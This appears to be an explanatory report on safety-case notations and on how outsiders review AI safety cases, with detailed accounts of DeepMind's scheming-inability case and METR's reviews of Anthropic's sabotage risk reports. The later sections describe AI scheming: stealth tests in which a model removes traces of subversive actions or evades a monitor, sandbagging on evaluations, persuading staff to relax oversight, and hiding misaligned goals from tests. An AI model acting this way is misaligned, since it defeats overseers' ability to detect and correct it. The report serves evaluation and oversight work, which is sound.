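The 2021 version of GSN added a dashed arrow that means "challenges". It can run from a goal or a solution to any element or arrow in the diagram. A cross drawn over an element or arrow means that a challenge has defeated it. SCSC connects the addition to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases, which followed the loss of the Nimrod.

Because a challenge can point at an arrow, GSN can show that an objection concerns a step of reasoning and not the evidence:

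```
Goal CG1: The proxy tasks are too hard to tell a skilled model
          from an unskilled one
    challenges    the "supported by" arrow from C1 to E1
```

The developer can answer with another goal that challenges CG1. If the objection succeeds, the cross goes on the arrow and not on E1, because the test results are still accurate.

GSN has no fixed rule for what happens to C1 and C0 next. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the standard leaves this to expert judgement, with the expectation that the author will probably redraw that part of the argument. The author also decides whether to keep the challenges in the final diagram. An outsider who receives a diagram without dashed arrows therefore can't tell whether nobody objected or the author deleted the objections.

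### Statuses in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 has stricter rules. A defeater is a red oval that points at the part of the argument in question, and anyone investigating it builds a small argument underneath to confirm or refute it. (FAN's "unless" introduces an objection but has no set place for its status.) The status of the defeater determines what happens to the claim it affects:

| Status | Meaning | Effect on the claim |
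| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | Nobody has investigated the objection | The claim becomes unsupported |
| Sustained | A good argument shows that the objection is correct | The claim is unsupported until the author changes the case, and perhaps the system |
| Refuted | A good argument shows that the objection is wrong | None |
| Addressed | The author has changed the case so that the objection no longer applies | None, and the objection stays as a comment |
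| Residual risk | The author accepts the objection as too minor to matter and explains why | None |

If a claim is unsupported, so is every claim that depends on it through and-links. A single unanswered doubt near the bottom can therefore leave the top claim unsupported, and the developer can't call the case finished without dealing with that doubt, even if only one sceptic raised it. An unsupported claim can still be true, though. If M turns out to have the skill, for example, C0 might still be true because of the filter.

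Answering only part of an objection doesn't resolve it. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A critic objects that they may be fine now but fail soon. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has looked at how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the objection is unresolved and the claim that the light works remains unsupported.

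The top claim's status alone could mislead a reader, because the rules treat residual risks as false defeaters, just like refuted objections. The top claim therefore looks the same whether the developer disproved an objection or accepted the risk. A director should ask for the list of residual risks and read the reason beside each.

The other is the link type. Bloomfield and colleagues' software offers both and-links and or-links, but they recommend an and-link even when an author offers two alternative arguments for the same claim, because with an or-link the author could finish one argument and neglect the other. If the developer of Model M followed this advice, a doubt about the proxy tasks would leave C0 unsupported, even though nobody had questioned the filter. With an or-link, C0 would still be supported.

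### Where to look for objections

The notations give people somewhere to write an objection but don't help them think of one. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched two decades of papers for published safety arguments that included defeaters. Few papers had any. Even with their own work on small drones, they ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, and they sorted the defeaters into seven categories. The drone examples below are theirs:

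| Category | Drone example | A similar objection to the Model M argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical fallacy | The battery has had no faults before, so it is healthy | M failed the tasks, so it lacks the skill |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates the length of the flight | Novices give M tools that the testers didn't |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence | All the test requests were in English |
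| Requirements | The published radio range may not allow for trees and buildings | The risk policy doesn't define "novice" |
| Structure | The transmitter has no backup | Nothing blocks requests while the filter is offline |
| Adversaries | Someone jams the radio | Someone steals M and runs it without the filter |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector | Novices use M in a way nobody has imagined |

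A director could use the table as a checklist and raise most of these objections without technical help, but labels can mislead. For example, Gohar and colleagues use the label "gambler's fallacy" for the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. That argument looks more like a hasty generalisation, and 100 good flights are at least some evidence of safety.

The uncertainty category also fits badly with the rules of Assurance 2.0. Nobody can refute the objection that something unforeseen might happen, so it would leave every safety case unsupported until the author accepted it as a residual risk. An objection is more useful if it describes what might go wrong.

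Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on one new safety case, for a system that decides whether small drones may fly. They acknowledge that the categories overlap and leave user testing to future work.

### Defeater Cards

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, then turned to how people describe objections. Many of the defeaters they had seen in the literature amounted to "unless it doesn't work". They drew 16 criteria for a good description from 46 papers and designed a form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. For the doubt about the proxy tasks, an abbreviated card might read:

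| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Status | Open |
| What | The step from E1 to C1. The tasks may be too hard for skilled models too. |
| Why | A low score supports C1 only if a skilled model would have scored higher. |
| Who | An auditor with no hacking expertise raised the objection. |
| When | It applies again whenever the developer changes the tasks. |
| Where | The proxy-task tests |
| How | Give the tasks to a model known to have the skill. Residual risk: that model may be good at different things. |

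A non-specialist can use the "who" field to check whether the person who raised an objection had expertise and whether the person who dismissed it did.

Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on two systems, one of which is a drone that combines radar, camera and radio data to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument relied on the assumption that the sensors would make up for one another's errors, but according to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make the errors worse. The proposed fix is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the card also lists radar clutter as a cause, and moving the camera wouldn't obviously help with that. A reader who knows nothing about drones could also ask how a delay of "more than 1.5 seconds" proves that the drone broke a 2-second limit.

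The other system is a program encoded in DNA. Its timing drifted when certain short strands were 6 to 7 units long. The card's status is "mitigated", but an outsider can see that the engineers' fix, which allows lengths of 5 to 7, still includes the lengths at which the timing drifted. The fix may well work anyway, because the engineers also changed the concentrations.

The team has published 12 more cards, covering seven systems, and reports that reviewers could understand the cards people wrote. It hasn't yet run a study with users. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", where a developer leaves out or mislabels serious objections, or records mostly trivial ones, to make a case look robust. A set of completed cards is therefore weak evidence for a safety case if the developer alone chose which objections to record.

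### Finding a crux by striking out premises

A reader with thirty objections needs to know which ones could change the conclusion. A crux is a premise or warrant whose failure would change the conclusion. The reader can find the cruxes by removing one line at a time, checking whether the conclusion still follows, and restoring the line before trying the next.

The Model M argument had seven lines when written as rules. Lines 1, 4 and 6 lead from the proxy-task results to C0, and lines 2, 5 and 7 lead from the filter results to C0. Line 3 is A1, the assumption that the tested versions are the deployed ones.

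| Struck out | Does C0 still follow? |
| --- | --- |
| Line 1, 4 or 6 | Yes, because of the filter |
| Line 2, 5 or 7 | Yes, because M lacks the skill |
| Line 3 (A1) | No, because both branches need it |

A1 is therefore the only crux. It is also the least conspicuous statement in the developer's text, added at the end almost as an afterthought. The strike-out test shows the director where to insist on an answer, but it doesn't show whether A1 is true. Tang argued that even an expert outsider can't currently confirm such a claim.

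One pass isn't enough if the reader already rejects a line. Line 6 depends on the doubtful warrant W4, that a model which can't carry out an attack can't help a novice much with one. If the reader leaves line 6 struck out and tests the others again, lines 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all cruxes, because only the filter branch is left. Line 7 depends on another doubtful warrant, W5, that a persistent novice gets too little past the filter to matter. Either doubt alone would leave C0 supported, but the two together don't.

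Of the 21 possible pairs of lines, there are 15 whose removal leaves C0 unsupported. An argument with 100 lines has 4,950 pairs, so a reader would need software to try them all. It is more practical to strike out every line that seems doubtful and then look for cruxes in what remains.

### Adding probabilities

A reader who strikes out a line treats it as either true or false. With probabilities, the reader can also see how much a small doubt matters. Suppose that A1 has a probability of 0.95 and that either C1 or C2 really would be enough for C0. If A1 is true, C1 and C2 each have a probability of 0.9 and are independent, so learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. If A1 is false, neither branch counts.

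```
At least one branch holds, given A1:  1 - (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99
Support for C0:                       0.95 × 0.99     = 0.9405
```

"Support" here is the probability that the argument works, so support of 94% doesn't mean there is a 6% chance of a cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 95% of the time. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are, not how sunny it will be.

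A reader who overlooks the shared assumption will get a different answer. Each branch, including A1, has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the reader treats the two branches as independent, the calculation is:

```
1 - (0.145 × 0.145) = 0.979
```

The remaining doubt now appears to be 2.1%, about a third of the actual 5.95%. The mistake is easy to make because the argument seems to have two separate safeguards, and repeating A1 in each branch of the diagram makes it more likely.

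The same calculation shows which improvements would help:

| Change | Support for C0 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.9405 |
| A1 becomes certain | 0.99 |
| C1 becomes certain, given A1 | 0.95 |
| C1 and C2 both become certain, given A1 | 0.95 |
| The reader rejects W4, so C1 no longer counts | 0.855 |

Further testing for hacking skill cannot raise the support above 0.95. Raising A1 from 0.95 to 0.96 would increase the support slightly more than making C1 certain. The developer should therefore check which versions it deployed before it runs another round of proxy tasks.

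The result also depends on C1 and C2 being independent when A1 is true, and they may not be. If the same team wrote both sets of tests and misunderstood how attackers work, both claims could fail together. Support ranges from 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, if they always fail together, to 0.95, if they never do. The reader can't work out where in that range the answer lies from the 0.9 probabilities alone.

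### The dispute over quantified confidence

The inputs in the Model M example are all invented, and those in a real safety case may not be much more reliable. Someone has to decide, usually by judgement, that A1 deserves 0.95 and not 0.8. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these judgements reproducible by asking a language model to play a panel of experts. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini the same question, showed them a summary of the answers and let them revise their estimates over at most five rounds.

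The panel considered eight defeaters to the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. It judged seven of them 62% to 73% likely to be correct, including the objections that testers under pressure may choose biased tasks (66%) and that overall scores may hide real abilities (68%). It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. If the eight were independent, the chance that all of them are wrong would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues don't treat these numbers as a final judgment of the safety case, because they expect that more work on it would deal with most of the defeaters.

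The estimates varied little when Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure, but copies of one model can easily agree on a wrong answer. As a check, they compared the panel with forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. On the questions they selected, the panel was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Many of the questions on which the two differed most concerned politics and organisations, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the panel can judge a hacking test.

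In a long argument, high confidence in each component can still leave too little confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the template with seven components, all necessary, and calculated that a reader must be 99.3% sure of each to have 95% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts and multiplying the probabilities gave the same figure. With 70 components, the reader would have to be about 99.93% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such levels for claims about the future, though they note that separate arguments for the same claim might help.

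In their paper on Defeater Cards, Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate numerical confidence to look rigorous. They cite Graydon and Holloway's 2017 investigation, which tested 12 methods of calculating it. Inventors usually support these methods with a worked example that gives a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a comparison with past systems, and the same method may give an absurd answer in other cases.

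The Model M argument is such a case. By default, the Assurance 2.0 software calculates the doubt about a claim by adding up the doubts about the claims beneath it. If the developer offers only the skill branch, the doubt is 14.5% and the confidence in C0 is 85.5%. If the developer adds the filter branch with an and-link, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for alternative arguments, the doubt rises to 29% and the confidence falls to 71%. The system then looks less safe, even though the developer has added a reason to believe C0. Users can override the default, but they have to notice the problem first.

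Bloomfield and colleagues want people to judge a safety case by whether its argument is sound and whether any credible new information could overturn it, rather than by its score. They use scores mainly to see which parts need more work and how much assurance a less risky system needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) likewise treat probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, deliberate challenge and residual risks.

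They also don't require numerical values for confirmation measures such as Good's. A reviewer can judge in words whether the test results support C1, leave it unsupported or count against it.

Barrett and colleagues found quantification difficult but thought attempting it could improve a safety case. They suggest estimating how likely each defeater is to be correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve, then using those estimates to decide which defeaters to investigate first. For Model M, A1 would probably come first, because both branches would fail if A1 failed and the developer should be able to check its own records in an afternoon.

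## Reviewing a published AI safety case step by step

Striking out premises tests an argument one line at a time. A reviewer of a whole safety case, which may be long, also has to decide what to check first. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, where a safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

### The GSN review steps

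The order of review that SCSC recommends comes from a procedure that Tim Kelly published in 2007. It has four steps:

1. Comprehension. Identify the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. This should be quick if the author used GSN properly.
2. Well-formedness. Look for faults of form, such as circular arguments.
3. Expressive sufficiency. Ask whether the author has explained the steps and defined the terms well enough for anyone to judge them.
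4. Criticism and defeat. Decide whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion.

Each step depends on the one before it and takes more effort and more knowledge of the system. SCSC suggests stopping when a step goes badly, since the argument may look weak at step 4 only because the author explained it badly at step 3. The developer of Model M never explained why a low score on the proxy tasks shows a lack of skill, so a company director could send the argument back at step 3 without judging the tasks.

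For step 4, SCSC lists six possible problems: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. A dependency problem arises, for example, when two pieces of evidence rely on the same flawed model of the system. A definition problem may be a claim so narrow that it's useless, such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays". SCSC wants reviewers to name the specific problem because the author learns much more from "lack of coverage" than from "insufficient argument".

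The fifth step is to audit the evidence, and part of it is easier than step 4. If the author claims that engineers have closed every hazard in the hazard log, anyone can check the log. Such a check would have exposed the open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case. It is harder to judge whether competent people produced the evidence. The hardest part is noticing that the author has left out evidence against a claim, which according to SCSC takes extensive knowledge of the field.

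### Holloway and Wasson's questions

SCSC's reviewer takes the whole argument through one stage before starting the next. Holloway and Wasson suggest finishing with one step of the argument before moving to another. They divide their first question, whether the syntax is proper, into seven. Here are the answers for the step from E1 to C1, as the developer of Model M first wrote it:

| Question | Answer |
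| --- | --- |
| Is there a single conclusion that can be true or false? | Yes: M lacks the skill |
| Is there a statement of the reasoning? | No |
| Is there at least one premise? | Yes: M solved 2 of 20 proxy tasks |
| Can each premise be true or false? | Yes |
| Can each defeater be true or false? | The developer listed none |
| Does every term without a well-known meaning have a definition? | No: "the skill" has none |
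| Does every reference to an outside document point to the right one? | The developer cited none |

The assessor may correct a minor flaw and carry on. Holloway and Wasson's example is a conclusion worded as an order ("Testing must reveal no errors"). The missing reasoning in the Model M argument isn't a minor flaw, because only the developer knows what reasoning it intended.

The other three questions for the assessor have two parts each. Are the premises believable and relevant? Is the reasoning relevant and consistent with current knowledge? How much confidence does the decision require, and does the argument provide that much? A director may be better able than an engineer to judge how much confidence is required, because that depends on what the company and the public could lose.

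For a longer argument, the assessor separates the steps, questions each one and combines the answers. Every step should be cogent, and every path through the argument should end in premises that the audience believes. A circular argument fails the second requirement because its path never ends.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of DeepMind's language models, lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. A model is misaligned if it has aims its developers didn't intend, and it schemes if it pursues them covertly. The argument was meant to hold even if Gemini was misaligned, and they didn't try to show that its aims were good.

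The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, together with the ability to exploit that knowledge. In outline, the argument is:

```
Model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm,
even if it was misaligned

  Claim 1: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs
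           top human-level stealth AND basic situational awareness
      Stealth:    Humans under default oversight cannot cause
                  severe harm, and oversight of AI is at least
                  as strong
      Awareness:  Expert consensus

  Claim 2: Model X lacks top human-level stealth
           OR basic situational awareness
      Stealth:    The proxy tasks reflect the stealth that real
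                  scheming requires, and the model does worse
                  on them than humans
      Awareness:  A model that fails the proxy tasks lacks basic
                  awareness, and the model fails them
```

"Default oversight" is the ordinary supervision that a company gives its employees. A reader who knows nothing about AI can confirm that the top step is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one, the model can't cause severe harm. A reader who doubts the conclusion must therefore doubt Claim 1 or Claim 2.

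### How the outside reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, is an outside review of this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield co-invented, so the team's opinion that the method worked well is not independent.

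The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Before they started, DeepMind explained what it had meant by the top claim, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers don't report what it said about the draft, so their paper gives only their side.

The reviewers began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every part of it, and then criticised each other's work. The team also described the system in more detail than DeepMind had and wrote three "counter-cases", arguing that the safety case failed to establish its conclusion, not that severe harm would occur.

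The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, and some of their complaints depend on that choice. For example, they wanted a log of hazards and an estimate of the remaining risk. A document that authorises deployment should have both, but few people would expect them in a research paper. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and its doubts more explicitly than most developers do.

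### Faults a reader could find on the page

DeepMind gave no precise definition of "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. A director could reasonably ask whether an accident that killed 200 people would count. The reviewers needed a threshold before they could go on, so they set their own at a single incident that caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

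The top claim is also broader than the text of the paper. It covers any severe harm that a misaligned model might cause, while the text is about severe harm through scheming. DeepMind wrote in the abstract that the models were "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm, but the diagram has the stronger "could not". DeepMind left the placeholders "Model X" and "deployment Y" unfilled. It described the setting as "internal deployment", which might mean within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

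Anyone can find these mismatches by comparing the diagram with the text, but the comparison won't show why they exist. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad claim deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

This assumption makes it unclear what kind of argument DeepMind was making. DeepMind called it an inability argument, but a premise about human oversight belongs in a control argument. The team noted this on first reading but did not pursue it. A director who knows the two terms could see the problem in the outline above, because Claim 1 relies on oversight to explain why a model would need so much stealth.

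The reviewers found evidence attached directly to claims, with no side-warrants. For example, DeepMind supported the claim that the proxy tasks reflect the stealth required in real scheming by citing the tests, but didn't explain why they were a good substitute. The step from E1 to C1 for Model M has the same omission.

Sometimes the evidence was missing. DeepMind labelled its support for the claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph stating that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. A reader can discover this just by following the reference.

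Finally, DeepMind listed objections to its own argument without resolving them. It said that the objections were important but that the safety case would still hold in the near future. It didn't explain why these residual risks were acceptable, as Assurance 2.0 would have required.

### Faults that took outside knowledge

The reviewers described two exceptions to the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Without such examples, a reader may find the claim plausible. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth, because the people involved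 already had access to a critical system and the ordinary checks failed.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A reader can see this without knowing anything about trading.

Both incidents were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant people can't cause severe harm *on purpose* without getting caught. But it would then have to narrow the claim and explain why a misaligned model couldn't do deliberately what a careless engineer did by mistake. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid unauthorised bets. That example would be harder to dismiss as an accident, but they don't develop it.

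Another problem became clear only when the reviewers read DeepMind's sources. DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus that a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. A careful outsider might doubt that two works amount to a consensus. The reviewers found that one of them, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the need for *some* awareness but sets no minimum level. The other, a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that need no awareness.

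The hardest question was what the proxy tasks showed. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, and the model failed most of them. Because nine of the 11 required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, the reviewers counted only about three different tests. Someone with no AI expertise could make the same count from a plain description of the tasks, but would need help interpreting the failures, because a model may understand its situation and still fail by giving up too soon or using its tools badly.

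The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were the most informative. One requires the model to do something subversive and then remove the traces, and the other to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. Failure on a third test, about long-term strategy, may only show that the model plans badly. The reviewers are inconsistent about the other two. In one appendix they treat the results as too ambiguous to help DeepMind much, and in another they count them as weak evidence against its claim.

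Their biggest concern was that DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself. They described a deployed system with 11 components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve its work, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them. A model that knows little about its situation might learn more from its memory or from documents that employees give it. The developer of Model M had written down its assumption that the tested and deployed versions were the same (A1). DeepMind needed a similar assumption about the whole system, which would have been harder to defend.

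The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how Gemini behaved on these tasks, but only weak support to the claims that it lacked stealth and awareness in deployment. A non-specialist can see that these claims differ, but can't say by how much.

Two members of the team reached these grades using the same comparison as Good's measure. They used words such as "moderate" and "weak" because numbers would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence carefully, but its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it only to reviewers who have the time.

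### The disputed "or"

DeepMind's Claim 2 uses an or-link, so it holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. The reviewers objected, partly because guidance on CAE discourages or-links on the grounds that an author often needs both subclaims to be confident enough in the main claim. They recommended an and-link, which would require DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities.

This objection is partly about logic and partly about AI. Any reader can work out what DeepMind has to show:

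| What a misaligned model needs to cause severe harm | What DeepMind has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Both abilities | The model lacks at least one |
| Either ability by itself | The model lacks both |
| Neither ability | Something else, since lacking both isn't enough |

So if Claim 1 is true, the "or" is correct. The reviewers' specific objections are really to Claim 1. They suggest that a stealthy model with no situational awareness could still do severe harm if its prompt contained the information it needed. They also suggest that an aware model with no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act openly if people supported what it was doing. Readers can judge how realistic these scenarios are only if they know how companies use their models.

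The CrowdStrike example belongs in the last row of the table. A model might need neither ability if it could cause that much damage through one bad update that its overseers accepted. In that case, replacing "or" with "and" would make the safety case harder to write without making its conclusion true.

There is still good reason to distrust the "or", because both branches assume that the model tried its best. If it was sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, neither set of results shows what it can do, so neither branch can serve as a backup for the other. DeepMind itself raised this problem for both branches. The reviewers add that a model with even modest awareness would have a reason to sandbag on tests of awareness, so DeepMind has to assume part of what those tests are supposed to show.

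### What the review added

In their appendix on logical validity, the reviewers list 20 defeaters, although the labels suggest there may have been two more. They mark 10 of the 20 as objections DeepMind had already raised. Arguably they should have marked 11, because they present as new the objection that DeepMind's pass mark for situational awareness was arbitrary, but also quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

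Anyone who read what DeepMind had written about its own limitations could therefore have found half of the objections. A developer's stated limitations are a good place for a non-specialist to start, if the developer is candid. Not all of the objections the reviewers added were technical. A careful reader could also have noticed that the top claim was too broad and that evidence for oversight was missing.

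Expertise seemed to help the reviewers find problems quickly. After the first reading, they could tell that the safety case was incomplete, and their combined notes already contained many of the faults they later worked out in detail. But reviewers with less experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance noticed less. The reviewers call this correlation clear but give no figures, and with only six people it could be chance.

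The exercise also doesn't show how well a non-specialist, such as a company director, would have done. Some of the six participants had never worked on a safety case, but all had strong scientific and technical backgrounds and had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before.

The reviewers spent some of the four person-months on work that DeepMind could have done more easily, such as describing the system and working out how serious a failure would be. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Following SCSC's advice to stop when a step goes badly would have had the same effect.

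### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, had much better access when it reviewed a similar document from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's review.

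For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, unpublished evidence and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its judgement to depend on. METR then graded the main claims on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

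METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues, but some of the remaining ones were new, so the drop isn't an exact count of its corrections.

A careful outsider might have raised some of these issues too. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, partly on the evidence that people could trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR thought this was barely evidence of unreliability, which is a problem of relevance in SCSC's terms. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical.

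METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two versions of the report, from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the second. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of its answers changed METR's assessment.

One of METR's concerns was whether any training tasks had rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the tasks for this and privately gave METR more of the results. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. An outsider with only the public report could not have justified that change, however well Anthropic had drawn the argument.

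In another private answer, Anthropic said that its tests of whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had some methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR could doubt this claim and still accept the conclusion because each of the four claims seems to support it only partially.

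METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement rested partly on how the model had behaved since its release, so a minister who sees only "METR agrees" might wrongly assume that METR found every step of Anthropic's argument convincing.

METR twice criticized Anthropic's reliance on a survey of its own staff. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR doubted that a small survey would reliably detect dangerous new abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of a broader Anthropic risk report, cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. A non-specialist could have raised this objection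 by asking what might happen short of full automation.

Anyone can check most of the criticisms of DeepMind's safety case against the published paper, but the reviewers had to guess at much of what DeepMind knew. METR could ask Anthropic questions, but readers have to trust METR's account of the private answers, and METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of them in good faith.

It also matters whether the company can control what the reviewer publishes. Some companies had previously required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of several AI companies, which had no right to approve the industry-level report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but cautioned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

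## Experiments on how well readers understand and find flaws

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests how well company directors can review a safety case by giving them one in GSN, CAE or FAN with known faults and counting how many they catch. The nearest evidence comes from a study of two reviewers who read real safety cases on unfamiliar subjects, and from experiments with engineers and students who read related documents.

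### Two reviewers, three safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues picked three industrial safety cases that people could follow without expert knowledge of the subject. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the other covered a proposal to treat the airspace of all the member states as a single system. The third concerned a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation.

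Two members of the team read the arguments separately and noted every step of reasoning that seemed faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on a final list. Subtracting that total from the sum of their individual counts gives the number that both had found:

| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
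| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Reviewer A later withdrew one of the three objections to the waste store, so the total there is 2. Overall, both reviewers found just 8 of the 45 faults.

The figures for aircraft separation need care because 15 of the 29 faults were the same bad inference in different places. Reviewer A flagged it a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B flagged it every time. But counting it once leaves 15 different faults and makes the agreement look even worse, because the repeated inference is the only fault both reviewers noticed. Each reviewer also found two examples of misleading language, with none in common.

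In the whole-airspace case, both reviewers noticed that the arguments ignored what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults they both missed. Reviewer A found 10 faults, including 4 of the 8 that reviewer B found. If A was equally likely to spot any fault, A found about half of them, so there were about 20 in total and both reviewers missed about 6. Both reviewers are more likely to notice obvious faults, so the true number could well be higher. With counts this small, though, the estimate could easily be wrong in either direction.

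Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more faults, not to measure how often the reviewers agreed, and they had no list of known faults to check the results against. Still, a company that relies on one careful reader should expect that reader to miss many faults.

Readers could find many of the faults without any knowledge of aviation. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight-crew training was valid. Only one of its four supporting statements was about validity. The other three reported only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, and a fully specified course may still be a bad one.

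Both reviewers knew at least the basics of fallacies, so they are more like an inspector from another industry than a company director. Reviewer A, who had more experience of logic, found a wider variety of faults in the aircraft separation case. Both thought the argument for the waste store was the best. It was also the only one they read in prose, but this is weak evidence about prose because the three arguments had different writers and subjects.

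### A list of 33 fallacies

The team then compiled a list of fallacies for safety professionals who had never studied logic. It drew on five existing lists, the longest with 107 entries, and ended up with 33 in eight groups. The examples here are for the Model M argument:

| Group | What to look for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circular reasoning | The claim appears among its own premises, or a definition makes it trivially true | A "harmful request" means one that the filter blocks |
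| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material hides a weak step | Ten pages on how polite M is |
| Fallacious appeals | An irrelevant authority or comparison serves as evidence | Other companies use the same filter |
| Mathematical fallacies | Mistakes with probabilities or samples | Only 20 proxy tasks |
| Unsupported assertions | A claim has no evidence | The tested versions are the deployed versions |
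| Anecdotal arguments | A claim holds in some cases, and the author generalises | One novice tried M and got nowhere |
| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs | Nothing about repeated attempts to get past the filter |
| Linguistic fallacies | Vague or shifting language | "Lacks the skill" changes its meaning |

Greenwell and colleagues grouped fallacies by the kind of argument in which they occur, so someone reviewing a statistical argument can go straight to the mathematical fallacies and check for each one. Most textbooks group fallacies by what is wrong with them, so readers have to diagnose the fault before they can look it up.

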